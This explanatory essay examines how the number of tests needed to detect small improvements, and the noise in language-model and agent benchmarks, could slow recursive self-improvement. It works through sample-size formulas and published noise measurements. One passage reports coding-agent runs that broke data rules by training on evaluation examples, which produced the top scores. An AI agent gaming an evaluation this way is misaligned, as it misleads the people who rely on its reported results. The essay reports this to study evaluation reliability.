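# Statistical power and the cost of evaluation as limits on recursive self-improvement

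## Why would testing limit an AI system that improves itself?

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the idea, in which a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Writers now use the term in several senses. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities into the making of later models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for improvement that needs no people at all. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its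 own successor autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point. The process is already partly automated at Anthropic, where by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, though people were still much better at choosing what to work on.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability rises once AI does most of the research on AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from when AI can replace a company's whole coding staff to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One of its forecasters gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The simulations included takeoffs that lasted months and takeoffs that stalled until more computing power arrived.

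Whether an AI takeoff sustains itself depends on how strong the feedback is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider what happens when AI algorithms become 1% more efficient while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. If the flow of new algorithmic improvements then grows by more than 1%, counting every route by which better algorithms help to find the next ones, progress accelerates on its own. If the flow grows by less than 1%, progress continues but its growth rate falls. A shortage of any research input can push the feedback below this threshold. One such input is experimental compute, the computing power that developers use to try and test ideas rather than to train the final model or serve users. Testing uses some of this compute and also takes time.

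### The self-improvement loop

Most practical attempts at self-improvement follow the same cycle. The system proposes a change to some part of itself, builds a version with that change (the candidate), and tests it against the current version (the incumbent). An acceptance rule determines from the test results whether the candidate replaces the incumbent, and the next cycle starts from whichever version is kept.

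*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small, clear example. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, and its harness is the prompts, tools and code that let it do so. The researchers kept the model fixed and let it edit the harness. For one of their benchmarks (fixed sets of automatically marked tasks), they used 64 command-line tasks.

A cycle with the model MiniMax M2.5 went roughly as follows. The agent attempted the tasks under its current harness, and the system grouped the failures by cause. In some failures the agent had never written the required output file, and in others it had got stuck repeating the same step. The same model then read a summary of these failures and drafted several small edits to the harness. One edit added an instruction to create a first version of the required file as early as possible and improve it later.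 Another interrupted the agent after 50 tool messages with an instruction to stop, take stock and choose the smallest remaining step. The system then ran each edited harness on the benchmark, with two attempts at every task.

The researchers had split the tasks into a visible set, whose transcripts the drafting model used to write edits, and a hidden set, whose transcripts it never saw. The loop kept an edit if the number of passes fell on neither set and rose on at least one. By the end, the pass rate had risen from 43.0% to 50.0% on the visible set and from 40.5% to 61.9% on the hidden set. Those are good results for a few sentences of new instructions, but the loop needed 128 attempts to decide on each candidate edit, however short.

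*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite serves its goals better than leaving the code as it is. Such a program must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. These proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that even whether an extra tool helps a coding agent depends on the underlying model's training and on the task. Self-improving systems therefore have to rely on evidence from tests, which can mislead.

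### Two possible errors

A self-improving AI system can keep a change that has no effect or makes it worse, and discard one that helps, because test scores vary by chance. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

The significance level of a test is the probability that it shows a difference when there is none. Its statistical power is the probability that it detects a real improvement of a given size.

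With a fixed number of coin tosses, lowering a test's significance level also lowers its power. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to check whether it favours heads, and will call it biased if at least 59 heads come up. A fair coin does this about 4% of the time, so the significance level is about 4%. If the coin actually lands heads 55% of the time, it reaches 59 heads in only about 24% of such trials. The test's power is therefore about 24%, and it misses the bias about three times out of four. Raising the threshold to 63 heads reduces false alarms to below 1%, but the power drops to about 7%.

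More tosses make a biased coin easier to detect. If we toss a coin 1,000 times and call it biased when it lands heads at least 527 times, we will still wrongly flag a fair coin less than 5% of the time, and we will catch the 55% coin about 93% of the time. But we will catch a coin that lands heads 51% of the time only about 15% of the time.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical test, and one of its tests is equivalent to checking whether a coin is fair. The incumbent and the candidate answer the same questions. The test sets aside every question that both get right or both get wrong, and counts how many of the rest the candidate got right. If the change does nothing, the candidate is right on each of these with probability one half, like a fair coin toss. Two versions that mostly agree therefore produce few tosses.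 A benchmark of 100 questions on which they disagree 20 times supplies only 20 tosses, which is very little evidence.

Loops often rely on weaker evidence than that. The Self-Harness acceptance rule requires only one extra pass and sets no significance level. An edit with no effect is as likely to score above the incumbent as below it on each of the two task sets. Because the rule accepts a gain on one set as long as the score on the other doesn't fall, it would accept such an edit more than a quarter of the time.

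Such errors also accumulate over many decisions. Wu and colleagues simulated loops of 40 rounds that judged each proposal on eight paired trials, and in one setting 76.5% of the loops adopted at least one useless or harmful change. A loop could avoid these changes by rejecting every proposal, but then it would never improve.

### What the loop changes

The cost of a test depends heavily on what the loop is changing. A change to a prompt or a harness is relatively cheap to test, because the loop can swap in the new text or code almost at once and the only cost is running the benchmark.

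A trained model costs more to produce because the candidate needs training before anyone can test it. The model is then fixed, so testing it again takes more benchmark questions but no more training.

A training method is anything that shapes future models, such as a learning rate, a mixture of data or an architecture. Training involves chance, so the same method produces a somewhat better model on one run and a somewhat worse one on another. A single good model is therefore weak evidence about the method behind it. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, evidence about one trained model does not justify changing the training procedure, and each observation about a procedure requires two new training runs, one with the old method and one with the new.

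The resources that testing takes already shape what researchers attempt. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper envisages agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but leaves this out of its experiments, partly because training a large model takes so much computing power. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research most where checking takes few resources, as in making a finished model run more efficiently, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. They also cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only about 10% to final training. The 90% includes exploration of every kind, so not all of it is testing in the sense meant here.

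Testing can take a lot of compute even when an agent improves only its harness or stored skills. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) counted the tokens (the units of text that language models read and write) that agents used for this kind of self-improvement. In three methods that test their changes, testing took between 74.8% and 93.6% of those tokens. Self-improvement used more tokens than the tasks did in every setting the paper studied. One method used 497 million tokens to re-test versions it already had, while the 89 tasks it was given took 182 million tokens to carry out.

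### The argument

Put together, these pieces suggest an argument that testing will hold back takeoff:

1. As an AI system gets better, the improvements still available to it get smaller.
2. Smaller improvements need more tests to detect.
3. The tasks that matter get longer, so each test costs more.
4. A self-improvement loop cannot go faster than its tests.
5. Therefore takeoff is slower than it would be if testing were free.

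It follows mathematically that smaller improvements take more tests to detect. The number of tests needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement, so detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many tests, provided the scores stay equally noisy. Greater intelligence doesn't change this for a given kind of test, although a clever experimenter may find a less noisy one.

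The claim that improvements get smaller is empirical, and the evidence for it is fairly indirect. Cunningham and colleagues recount economists' finding that ideas become harder to find, so that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. Estimates for software and AI algorithms suggest the same, unless some further feedback comes in. But these findings concern effort, not the size of each improvement. Good ideas could become rarer while each one stays as large as before, and large improvements are easy to detect even if they are rare. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert offers more direct evidence in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He writes that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable one, lies in the last 1–3% of performance, though this is a practitioner's judgement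 and not a measurement. Anthropic also describes most progress as incremental, with major new ideas arriving years apart, but gains can be small without getting smaller over time.

The claim that tasks are getting longer is also empirical, and the evidence for it is much better. The usual measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours, with the doubling time down to roughly four months. METR put the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. It is less certain that longer tasks make testing more expensive, because the horizon is measured in hours of human work, and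 a machine may do the same task in far less time and for far less money. It is also unclear how often a self-improvement loop has to test on the longest tasks, since shorter ones might predict the result.

The premise about the loop's speed combines both kinds of claim. Its mathematical part is Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. If testing takes half of each cycle, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the loop's speed. Anthropic has already run into a version of this, when human review became a bottleneck as AI-written code piled up. Lambert expects the time needed to run experiments to be one of the last limits on progress.

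How much of each cycle testing takes and how far tests can run in parallel are empirical questions. The premise also assumes that a self-improving system has to test its changes before keeping them. Zhang, Li and Wang give some reason to doubt that. Their simplest method rewrote a short note of lessons after failed tasks and never tested the rewrite, yet it matched or beat the accuracy of the three methods that did test, while using roughly a third of the tokens.

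The conclusion that takeoff would be "slower" does not specify by how much. A takeoff that would have taken six months might take seven months or ten years. Models of takeoff can quantify such delays. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, the pace depends partly on the delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. Until recently, the AI Futures Project's forecasts left out the time a developer needs to retrain its models with newly discovered algorithms. When the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added this time, very fast takeoffs became less likely in the forecast and takeoff as a whole became somewhat slower.

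## How many tests does it take to detect an improvement?

The delay from testing depends first on the number of runs, where a run is one attempt by one system at one task. Statisticians worked out how to calculate this number long before language models existed, since a medical trial of two treatments has the same form as a test of two AI systems. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard calculation for surgeons who plan trials, and it can be adapted to pass rates in a few steps.

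### The basic formula

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each make n runs, and every run is on a different task picked at random. Let p be the pass rate, which is nearly the same for both systems. Let δ (delta) be the true difference between their pass rates, as a fraction, so a gain of 2 percentage points is 0.02.

A run scores 1 if it passes, with probability p, and 0 if it fails. The variance of this score, a measure of how widely it scatters, is p(1 − p). Averaging n runs divides the variance by n. The difference between two such averages contains the noise of both, so its variance is 2p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured difference and the true one.

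A test at the 5% significance level reports a difference when the measured gap lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance alone carries it that far 5% of the time, half of it in the candidate's favour and half in the incumbent's. If the candidate really is better by δ, the measured gap scatters around δ instead of around zero. To clear the bar 80% of the time, δ has to sit 0.84 standard errors above it. So δ must equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives:

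n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

At a pass rate of 50%, the formula gives these numbers:

| True gain (points) | Runs per system |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 390 |
| 5 | about 1,570 |
| 2 | about 9,800 |
| 1 | about 39,200 |

The 5% significance level and 80% power are conventions. Raising the power to 90% would replace 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula and increase every figure by about a third. The pass rate matters even less between 30% and 70%, where p(1 − p) only varies from 0.21 to 0.25. The size of the gain matters far more, because the formula squares it.

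Self-Harness tested each edit with 128 attempts. If we treat those attempts as independent, the smallest gain it could reliably have detected from a single edit was about 17 points. The combined gain from all its edits was larger than that on only one of its two sets of tasks.

### Two sources of chance

The formula assumes a new random task for every run. Real benchmarks have a fixed list of tasks, so a loop that needs more runs often has to repeat tasks. Whether repeating them helps depends on where the noise comes from.

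Run-to-run variance is how much a score changes when the same system repeats the same tasks. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, compares two agent configurations on five coding tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, one configuration led by 0.054, almost entirely because of a 0.3 lead on a single task. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times. The lead on that task vanished, because it had come from one bad run by the lower-scoring configuration, and the overall lead fell to 0.0035, too small to distinguish from zero.

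The rest is task-sampling variance, which is how much the score would change if the benchmark had drawn different tasks of the same kind. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with no run-to-run variance. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and each model gives the same answers on every run. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52. Another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each score typically moves by about 5 from one set of questions to the next.

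Task-sampling variance only matters to someone who cares about tasks beyond the benchmark. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that if only the gap on these exact prompts counts, that gap is a fixed quantity and no hypothesis test is needed. Wang's examples include a driving exam with published questions and a famous open problem. The variance does matter for a self-improving system, because it uses its benchmark to predict how well it will do on later work. A change that helps only on the benchmark's own tasks is of no use to it.

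*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) combines the two kinds of variance in one framework for language models. Each task has its own probability of a pass. The variance of a single run is the variance of those probabilities across tasks (task-sampling variance) plus the average variance of the outcome on a given task (run-to-run variance).

In one of Miller's examples, a system's probabilities of solving the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The total variance is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of tasks and 1/6 from the runs. Repeating every task divides the 1/6 by the number of runs but leaves the 1/12 unchanged. Two runs per task lower the total variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can lower it by more than two thirds. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the standard error of the system's score is 5 points with one run per task and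 never drops below about 2.9, however many times each task is run.

Miller advises against reducing run-to-run variance by turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. In the same example, with questions that need a one-word answer of true or false, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so each question becomes a certain pass or a certain fail. This removes the run-to-run variance but triples the task-sampling variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total stays the same, and repeating the test can no longer reduce it. A loop that will use its agent at the normal temperature would also be testing an agent that behaves differently from the one it will use.

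### Tasks that come in groups

Adding tasks helps less than expected if the tasks resemble each other. Some reading tests ask many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get most of its questions wrong. To account for this, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from whole groups, or clusters, of related questions.

The correction for related questions can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. In Miller's analysis of results from Anthropic's models, its clustered standard error was just over three times the ordinary one. Because the sample needed grows with the square of the standard error, those 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. For a mathematics test that contains every problem in ten languages, the clustered standard error was nearly twice the ordinary one, but for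 another reading test it was only 10% larger. Coding benchmarks often draw many tasks from the same few software projects, so they could have the same problem.

### Testing both systems on the same tasks

So far the incumbent and the candidate have faced separate tasks, and one of them may have had an easier draw. In a paired comparison both attempt the same tasks. Each task then gives a difference of +1 if only the candidate passes, −1 if only the incumbent passes, and 0 if they do equally well. If d is the share of tasks on which the two disagree, the variance of these differences is d − δ², and the number of tasks needed is:

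n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The pass rate has dropped out. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) stresses, the noise in a paired comparison depends on how often the two models disagree, and not on how hard the benchmark is. The saving can be considerable:

| True gain (points) | Separate tasks, 50% pass rate | Same tasks, 25% disagreement | Same tasks, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
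| 5 | 1,570 | 780 | 310 |
| 2 | 9,800 | 4,900 | 1,950 |
| 1 | 39,200 | 19,600 | 7,800 |

(Each figure is the number of runs per system, with one run per task.)

Which column applies depends largely on run-to-run variance, because the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task, two identical copies will disagree on half the tasks, meaning that one passes and the other fails, and pairing saves nothing. If the agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, the copies will never disagree. Language models fall in between. Wang found that with one run per question, the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), which means about 25% disagreement at a 50% pass rate. Pairing therefore typically halves the number of runs needed. The 10% column is realistic for systems that are unusually consistent or that already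 pass nearly 90% of their tasks.

Miller's sample-size formula covers both pairing and repetition. In a slightly simplified form, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (T + 2R/K) / δ²

K is the number of times each system attempts each task, and R is the run-to-run variance of one system. T is the task-sampling variance that remains after pairing, which is large if the two systems are good at different tasks and zero if the candidate is better by the same amount on every task.

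Miller works through a case with no run-to-run variance, in which the two systems' chances of success on each task have a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. The correct figure is about 730, because Miller puts T at 1/9 when the stated assumptions make it 1/12. The advice is still sound and, if anything, too modest, since adding the run-to-run variance of the earlier example, with one attempt per question, raises the requirement to about 3,600.

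The formula also shows how much repeating questions helps. Under the same assumptions, a test of 198 questions can detect a difference of 12.8 points with one attempt at each question and 6.8 points with ten. (Miller gives 13.2 and 7.5 because of the same slip.) No number of attempts would bring the detectable difference below 5.7 points. Using the same 1,980 runs on 1,980 different questions would bring it down to 4.1 points, so new questions are more useful than repeats if they are available.

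Wang notes that leading benchmarks for agents tend to have fewer than 1,000 tasks, and some have fewer than 100. Repeating each task requires more runs, but it makes a small benchmark more useful. It works best when the two systems are alike, as an incumbent and a slightly edited candidate usually are. Such systems tend to fail on the same tasks, so the difference between them varies little from task to task, and nearly all the remaining noise is run-to-run. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, Wang calculates that two models with pass rates near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the comparison is neither paired nor averaged over repeats. If it is both paired and averaged, 2 to 4 points are enough.

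### Tests that are too small

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warned early that language researchers were ignoring statistical power. It compared the gains that papers had claimed on GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tests, with the smallest gains each test could reliably detect. One test with 1,725 items could reliably detect only improvements of about 1.6 points or more, but the average claimed improvement on it was 0.6. Another test, with nearly 391,000 items, could detect an improvement of 0.1 points. Of all the claimed improvements the paper examined, only 46% were likely to have had adequate power.

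Even when pairing works very well, a benchmark can fail to separate the best systems. *PolyRoute* (2026) is a benchmark with 322 test items in twelve languages. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on just 3.6% of the items. At a stricter significance level of 1%, with the usual 80% power, the smallest detectable difference between such systems is still 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, so the benchmark cannot rank them.

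A small test mostly misses real improvements, and Card and colleagues also emphasise that the significant results it does produce tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes reverse it. Suppose a loop gives each system 392 runs, enough to detect a 10-point gain, and the candidate is really better by 1 point. The measured gap has to exceed 7 points to count as significant. The candidate will lead by that much less than 5% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain will be at least seven times the true one. About one significant result in five will favour the incumbent, which is the worse system. Adding up the measured gains would therefore make the loop's improvement seem much faster than it was.

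### Many small steps

A self-improvement loop has to pass repeated tests, so the total amount of testing becomes very large when each improvement is small. The following rule is an original calculation from the formula above, not a published result.

Suppose a system can gain 10 points in total, either in one step or in k equal steps, each confirmed separately before the next begins. Each step is k times smaller than the whole, so confirming it takes k² times as many runs. There are k of these steps, so the total is k³ times as large:

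| Number of steps | Gain per step (points) | Runs per system for each step | Total runs per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 392 | 392 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| 5 | 2 | 9,800 | 49,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 39,200 | 392,000 |

The same 10 points cost a thousand times as much when they arrive one at a time.

The calculation assumes that the pass rate stays near 50%, that the two systems run on separate tasks, and that every test uses new runs, a 5% significance level and 80% power. It also assumes that the loop tests only real improvements, and tests each one once.

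Several of these assumptions change the totals but not their ratio. If only one candidate in ten helps, the loop needs about ten times as many tests whether its steps are large or small. Reusing the incumbent's old runs would save up to about half the total in either case. At 80% power, the loop will miss one real improvement in five, so the ten small tests yield 8 points on average, as does the single large test, which has an 80% chance of yielding 10.

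Pairing could change the ratio, because a small edit may affect only a few tasks, so the rate of disagreement shrinks along with the gain. If the two shrink in proportion, halving the gain only doubles the number of runs each test needs, and the total grows with k² instead of k³. This would hold for a system that always gives the same result on the same task. But a language-model agent's results vary from run to run, and the disagreement this causes remains however small the edit is. Averaging over repeats reduces it but requires more runs, so k³ is the better guide for these agents.

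The most important assumption is that each step needs its own confirmation. A loop could instead test several changes together, stop a test early when the result is clear, or keep promising changes without waiting for statistical significance. Each option has risks, but the thousandfold difference shows how much a loop could gain by not testing tiny changes separately.

### Close to a perfect score

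As a system's benchmark score approaches 100%, the possible improvements shrink because few points are left to gain. Smaller improvements take more tests to detect, but lower variance partly offsets this, since a system that almost always passes gets very steady scores.

Suppose a change removes a tenth of all failures. At a pass rate of 50%, this is a gain of 5 points, and confirming it takes about 1,570 runs per system on separate tasks. At 90%, it is a gain of 1 point and takes about 14,100 runs. At 99%, it is a gain of 0.1 points and takes about 155,000. From 90% to 99%, the gain shrinks tenfold, which would require a hundred times as many runs if the variance stayed the same, but the variance also falls, so the number of runs rises elevenfold.

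Let g = 1 − p be the remaining gap, and suppose the change closes a fixed share s of it, so that δ = sg. When p is close to 1, p(1 − p) is almost equal to g. The formula then divides g by s²g², which gives 1/(s²g), so the number of tests needed is proportional to 1/g, not 1/g².

When the incumbent system's pass rate is close to 100%, detecting a 10% reduction in its failure rate requires observing roughly 1,500 of its failures, whatever the exact pass rate. A system that fails one task in ten produces that many failures in about 15,000 runs, and a system that fails one in a hundred needs about 150,000.

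The cost grows much more slowly than under the cube rule, but a loop that keeps removing a tenth of its remaining failures will still double its cost per test each time its failure rate halves. The latest halving will therefore cost about as much as all the earlier ones together. Harder tasks would bring the pass rate back towards 50%, where the same proportional reduction in failures raises it by more percentage points, but they may also cost more per run.

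### Stricter tests

A two-sided test at the 5% level would wrongly favour about 25 out of 1,000 useless changes. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 tests at or below 5%, each test has to use a level of 0.005%.

Correcting for 1,000 tests only triples the number of runs needed. In *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power*, Lazzeroni and Ray (2010) calculated how correction affects sample size in genetics, where a single study may test a million places in the genome. At 80% power, correcting for 10 tests takes 1.69 times the sample that one test needs, correcting for 1,000 takes 3.06 times, and correcting for a million takes 5.06 times. Each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds roughly 0.68 times the single-test sample.

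The number of tests needed rises so slowly because large chance deviations are extremely rare. Raising the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 4.06 makes a false alarm a thousand times less likely. The same correction applies when a loop compares several candidates at once on one set of tasks. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to such comparisons, for any number of models.

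Reliably detecting a 1-point gain at a 50% pass rate takes 39,200 runs per system at the ordinary 5% significance level, and about 120,000 if the loop also guards against false alarms across 1,000 tests. Using those 120,000 runs at the 5% level instead would reduce the smallest gain the loop could reliably detect only from 1 point to 0.57.

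## How noisy are language-model benchmarks in practice?

The formulas above need a measured value for the noise. For coding agents, the largest set of measurements comes from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the fix. The researchers tested 12 configurations, which combined three open-weight models (which anyone can download), two harnesses and two temperature settings. A benchmark pass is one run on every task, giving one overall score. They made ten passes with each configuration, or 60,000 runs in all.

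Each configuration's score varied across its ten passes, even though nothing changed between them. The gap between the best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The model Qwen3-32B, run in the R2E-Gym harness, solved 21.4% of the tasks on its worst pass and 26.4% on its best. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of one pass from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

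Two runs at the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a web framework. Two runs began with the same 93 tokens. In one, the model went straight to a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the other, it searched more widely, read more of the code and solved the task. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a trivial difference in wording can lead to a different plan.

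On many tasks, the same agent passes on some attempts and fails on others. The model DeepSWE-preview, also in R2E-Gym, passed 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it passed 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on 37.4% of tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues then calculated how many passes each agent needs for a comparison with 80% power at the 5% significance level. This is the earlier sample-size formula with whole passes in place of single runs:

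| True gain (points) | Lowest noise (SD 0.7) | Median noise (SD 1.5) | Highest noise (SD 1.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(SD is the standard deviation between passes, in points.)

Thirty-six passes are 18,000 runs per agent, which is close to the 19,600 that the formula gave for a paired comparison with 25% disagreement. A single pass with each agent is enough to reliably detect only gains of about 6 points or more.

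### Why temperature 0 does not help

Half of the configurations ran at temperature 0, where a model should in theory give the same output on every run. The standard deviation was still between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and it wasn't lower than at the normal temperature for any agent. Temperature 0 also made DeepSWE-preview much worse. Its average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in the simpler of the two harnesses.

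The remaining randomness comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the results are rounded. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines, who say the same prompt can produce different outputs mainly because batch size varies with the load on the server. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then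 generates the rest of its output from a different text.

*Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (Pan, 2026) describes a test in which Thinking Machines researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a large model at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers. After they rewrote the low-level code so that batch size no longer affected the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy at temperature 0 also varied across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and that higher-precision arithmetic made results much more repeatable.

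Even perfect repeatability would not solve the problem for a self-improvement loop. As in Miller's example, repeated runs would give the same result, so they could no longer average out the luck. Even a one-word edit to the prompt could make the candidate's output diverge from the incumbent's.

### The same 500 tasks

Every pass in the SWE-bench measurements used the same tasks, so the power table covers run-to-run variance and leaves out task-sampling variance. On 500 tasks, a single pass with a score of 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the two kinds of chance together. If run-to-run variance contributes 1.5 points, the choice of tasks contributes about 1.7. (The squares of the errors add up, not the errors themselves.)

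A paired comparison of similar systems cancels most of the noise from the choice of tasks. Wang compared two coding models on SWE-bench Verified as they trained from the same starting point, and the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the run-to-run standard error.

Even a sixth matters after many repeats. If the same ratio held for the agents in the power table, the smallest gain reliably detectable with 36 passes each would be about 1.4 points on new tasks of the same kind, not 1 point. More passes could not bring this minimum much below 1 point, because the 500 tasks would be the limit.

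Benchmarks reach this limit much sooner when they have fewer tasks or compare systems that differ more. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, and its public leaderboard requires at least five attempts at each. A LessWrong post, *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, tested the gaps between agents with a method that accounts for the choice of tasks. The test could not separate 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours in the ranking, or 23% of all 325 possible pairs. The agents were fairly consistent from one attempt to the next, so the main problem was too few tasks, and more attempts at the same 89 would have helped little. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would have understated the uncertainty by half.

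### One task, 52 runs

Pass/fail scoring hides differences in the quality of an agent's work. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated one task many times and scored the results on a continuous scale. Each agent had to improve working code that trains a small model to predict whether a flight will leave late. The score was the probability that the resulting model ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agent never saw. The starting code scored 0.7148.

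Six pairings of a harness with a language model were each run 52 times. Scores within a pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of all six pairings lay within 0.0095 of each other. Chance variation between runs therefore affected a single run's score more than the choice of pairing did. Almost none of this variation came from the scoring, since retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002.

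With three runs of each, the weaker of two harnesses on the same model looked better in 28% to 44% of possible draws. Detecting the difference would have taken 39 to 113 runs of each harness. Detecting the improvement from a larger model in the same family would have taken about 21 runs of each model, but with one run of each, the smaller model would still have looked better 28% of the time. These counts are probably too low, because they use the widest gaps that happened to appear in the data.

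Finding a good program took far fewer runs than identifying the better agent. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as using the larger model did. A loop that improves a finished product, such as code whose score it can measure precisely, can therefore make a few attempts and keep the best one. A loop that improves the agent itself has to estimate the new agent's average performance, which takes many more runs.

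Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules on data, for instance by training on examples reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven best scores. A loop that kept only the top scorer would therefore have kept a run that broke the rules. Even the programs that followed the rules retained only about a third of their gain when the researchers tested them on flights from the following year. More runs would have measured the original gain more precisely, but they wouldn't have shown that most of it was temporary.

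### Noise from the test equipment

The computing resources available to a coding agent affect its benchmark score. Segato (2026) at Anthropic measured this effect in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* by varying only those resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, keeping the model, harness and tasks fixed. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limits than with strictly enforced limits. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, giving the agent five times the standard allowance raised the score by only 1.5 points.

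Part of the effect came from accidental crashes. Under strict limits, a brief spike in memory use could end a run that might otherwise have succeeded, and equipment errors affected 5.8% of runs. Allowing three times the stated resources cut these errors to 2.1% without a clear change in the score. Resources beyond that made the tasks easier. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-science tools, and the run crashed unless it had plenty of memory.

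Time limits have similar effects. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports gains of 5 to 10 points on the same benchmark when both memory and time limits were removed, mostly from a handful of tasks. Slow responses from the model's server count against the agent's time limit, so an agent can fail a task because other customers are using the server heavily. Segato adds that, anecdotally, pass rates seem to vary with the time of day.

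*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that infrastructure failures made up roughly 27% of a large collection of Terminal-Bench runs. The paper sensibly excludes these runs from its analysis, but at that failure rate a tester has to start about 37% more runs to get the same number of usable ones.

A self-improvement loop can avoid much of this by testing the incumbent and the candidate on the same machines at the same time, but it then gives up the saving from reusing the incumbent's old runs. If the servers were slower during those runs, reusing them would make the candidate look better than it is. Benchmarks can also improve. For version 4.0, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench first ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed and then chose limits that did not affect the scores, which reduced timeouts and errors.

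### Noise between training runs

When a self-improvement loop changes a training method, the new model's score also varies with the training seed, a number that determines random choices such as the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Repeating a benchmark on the finished model does not reduce this variation.

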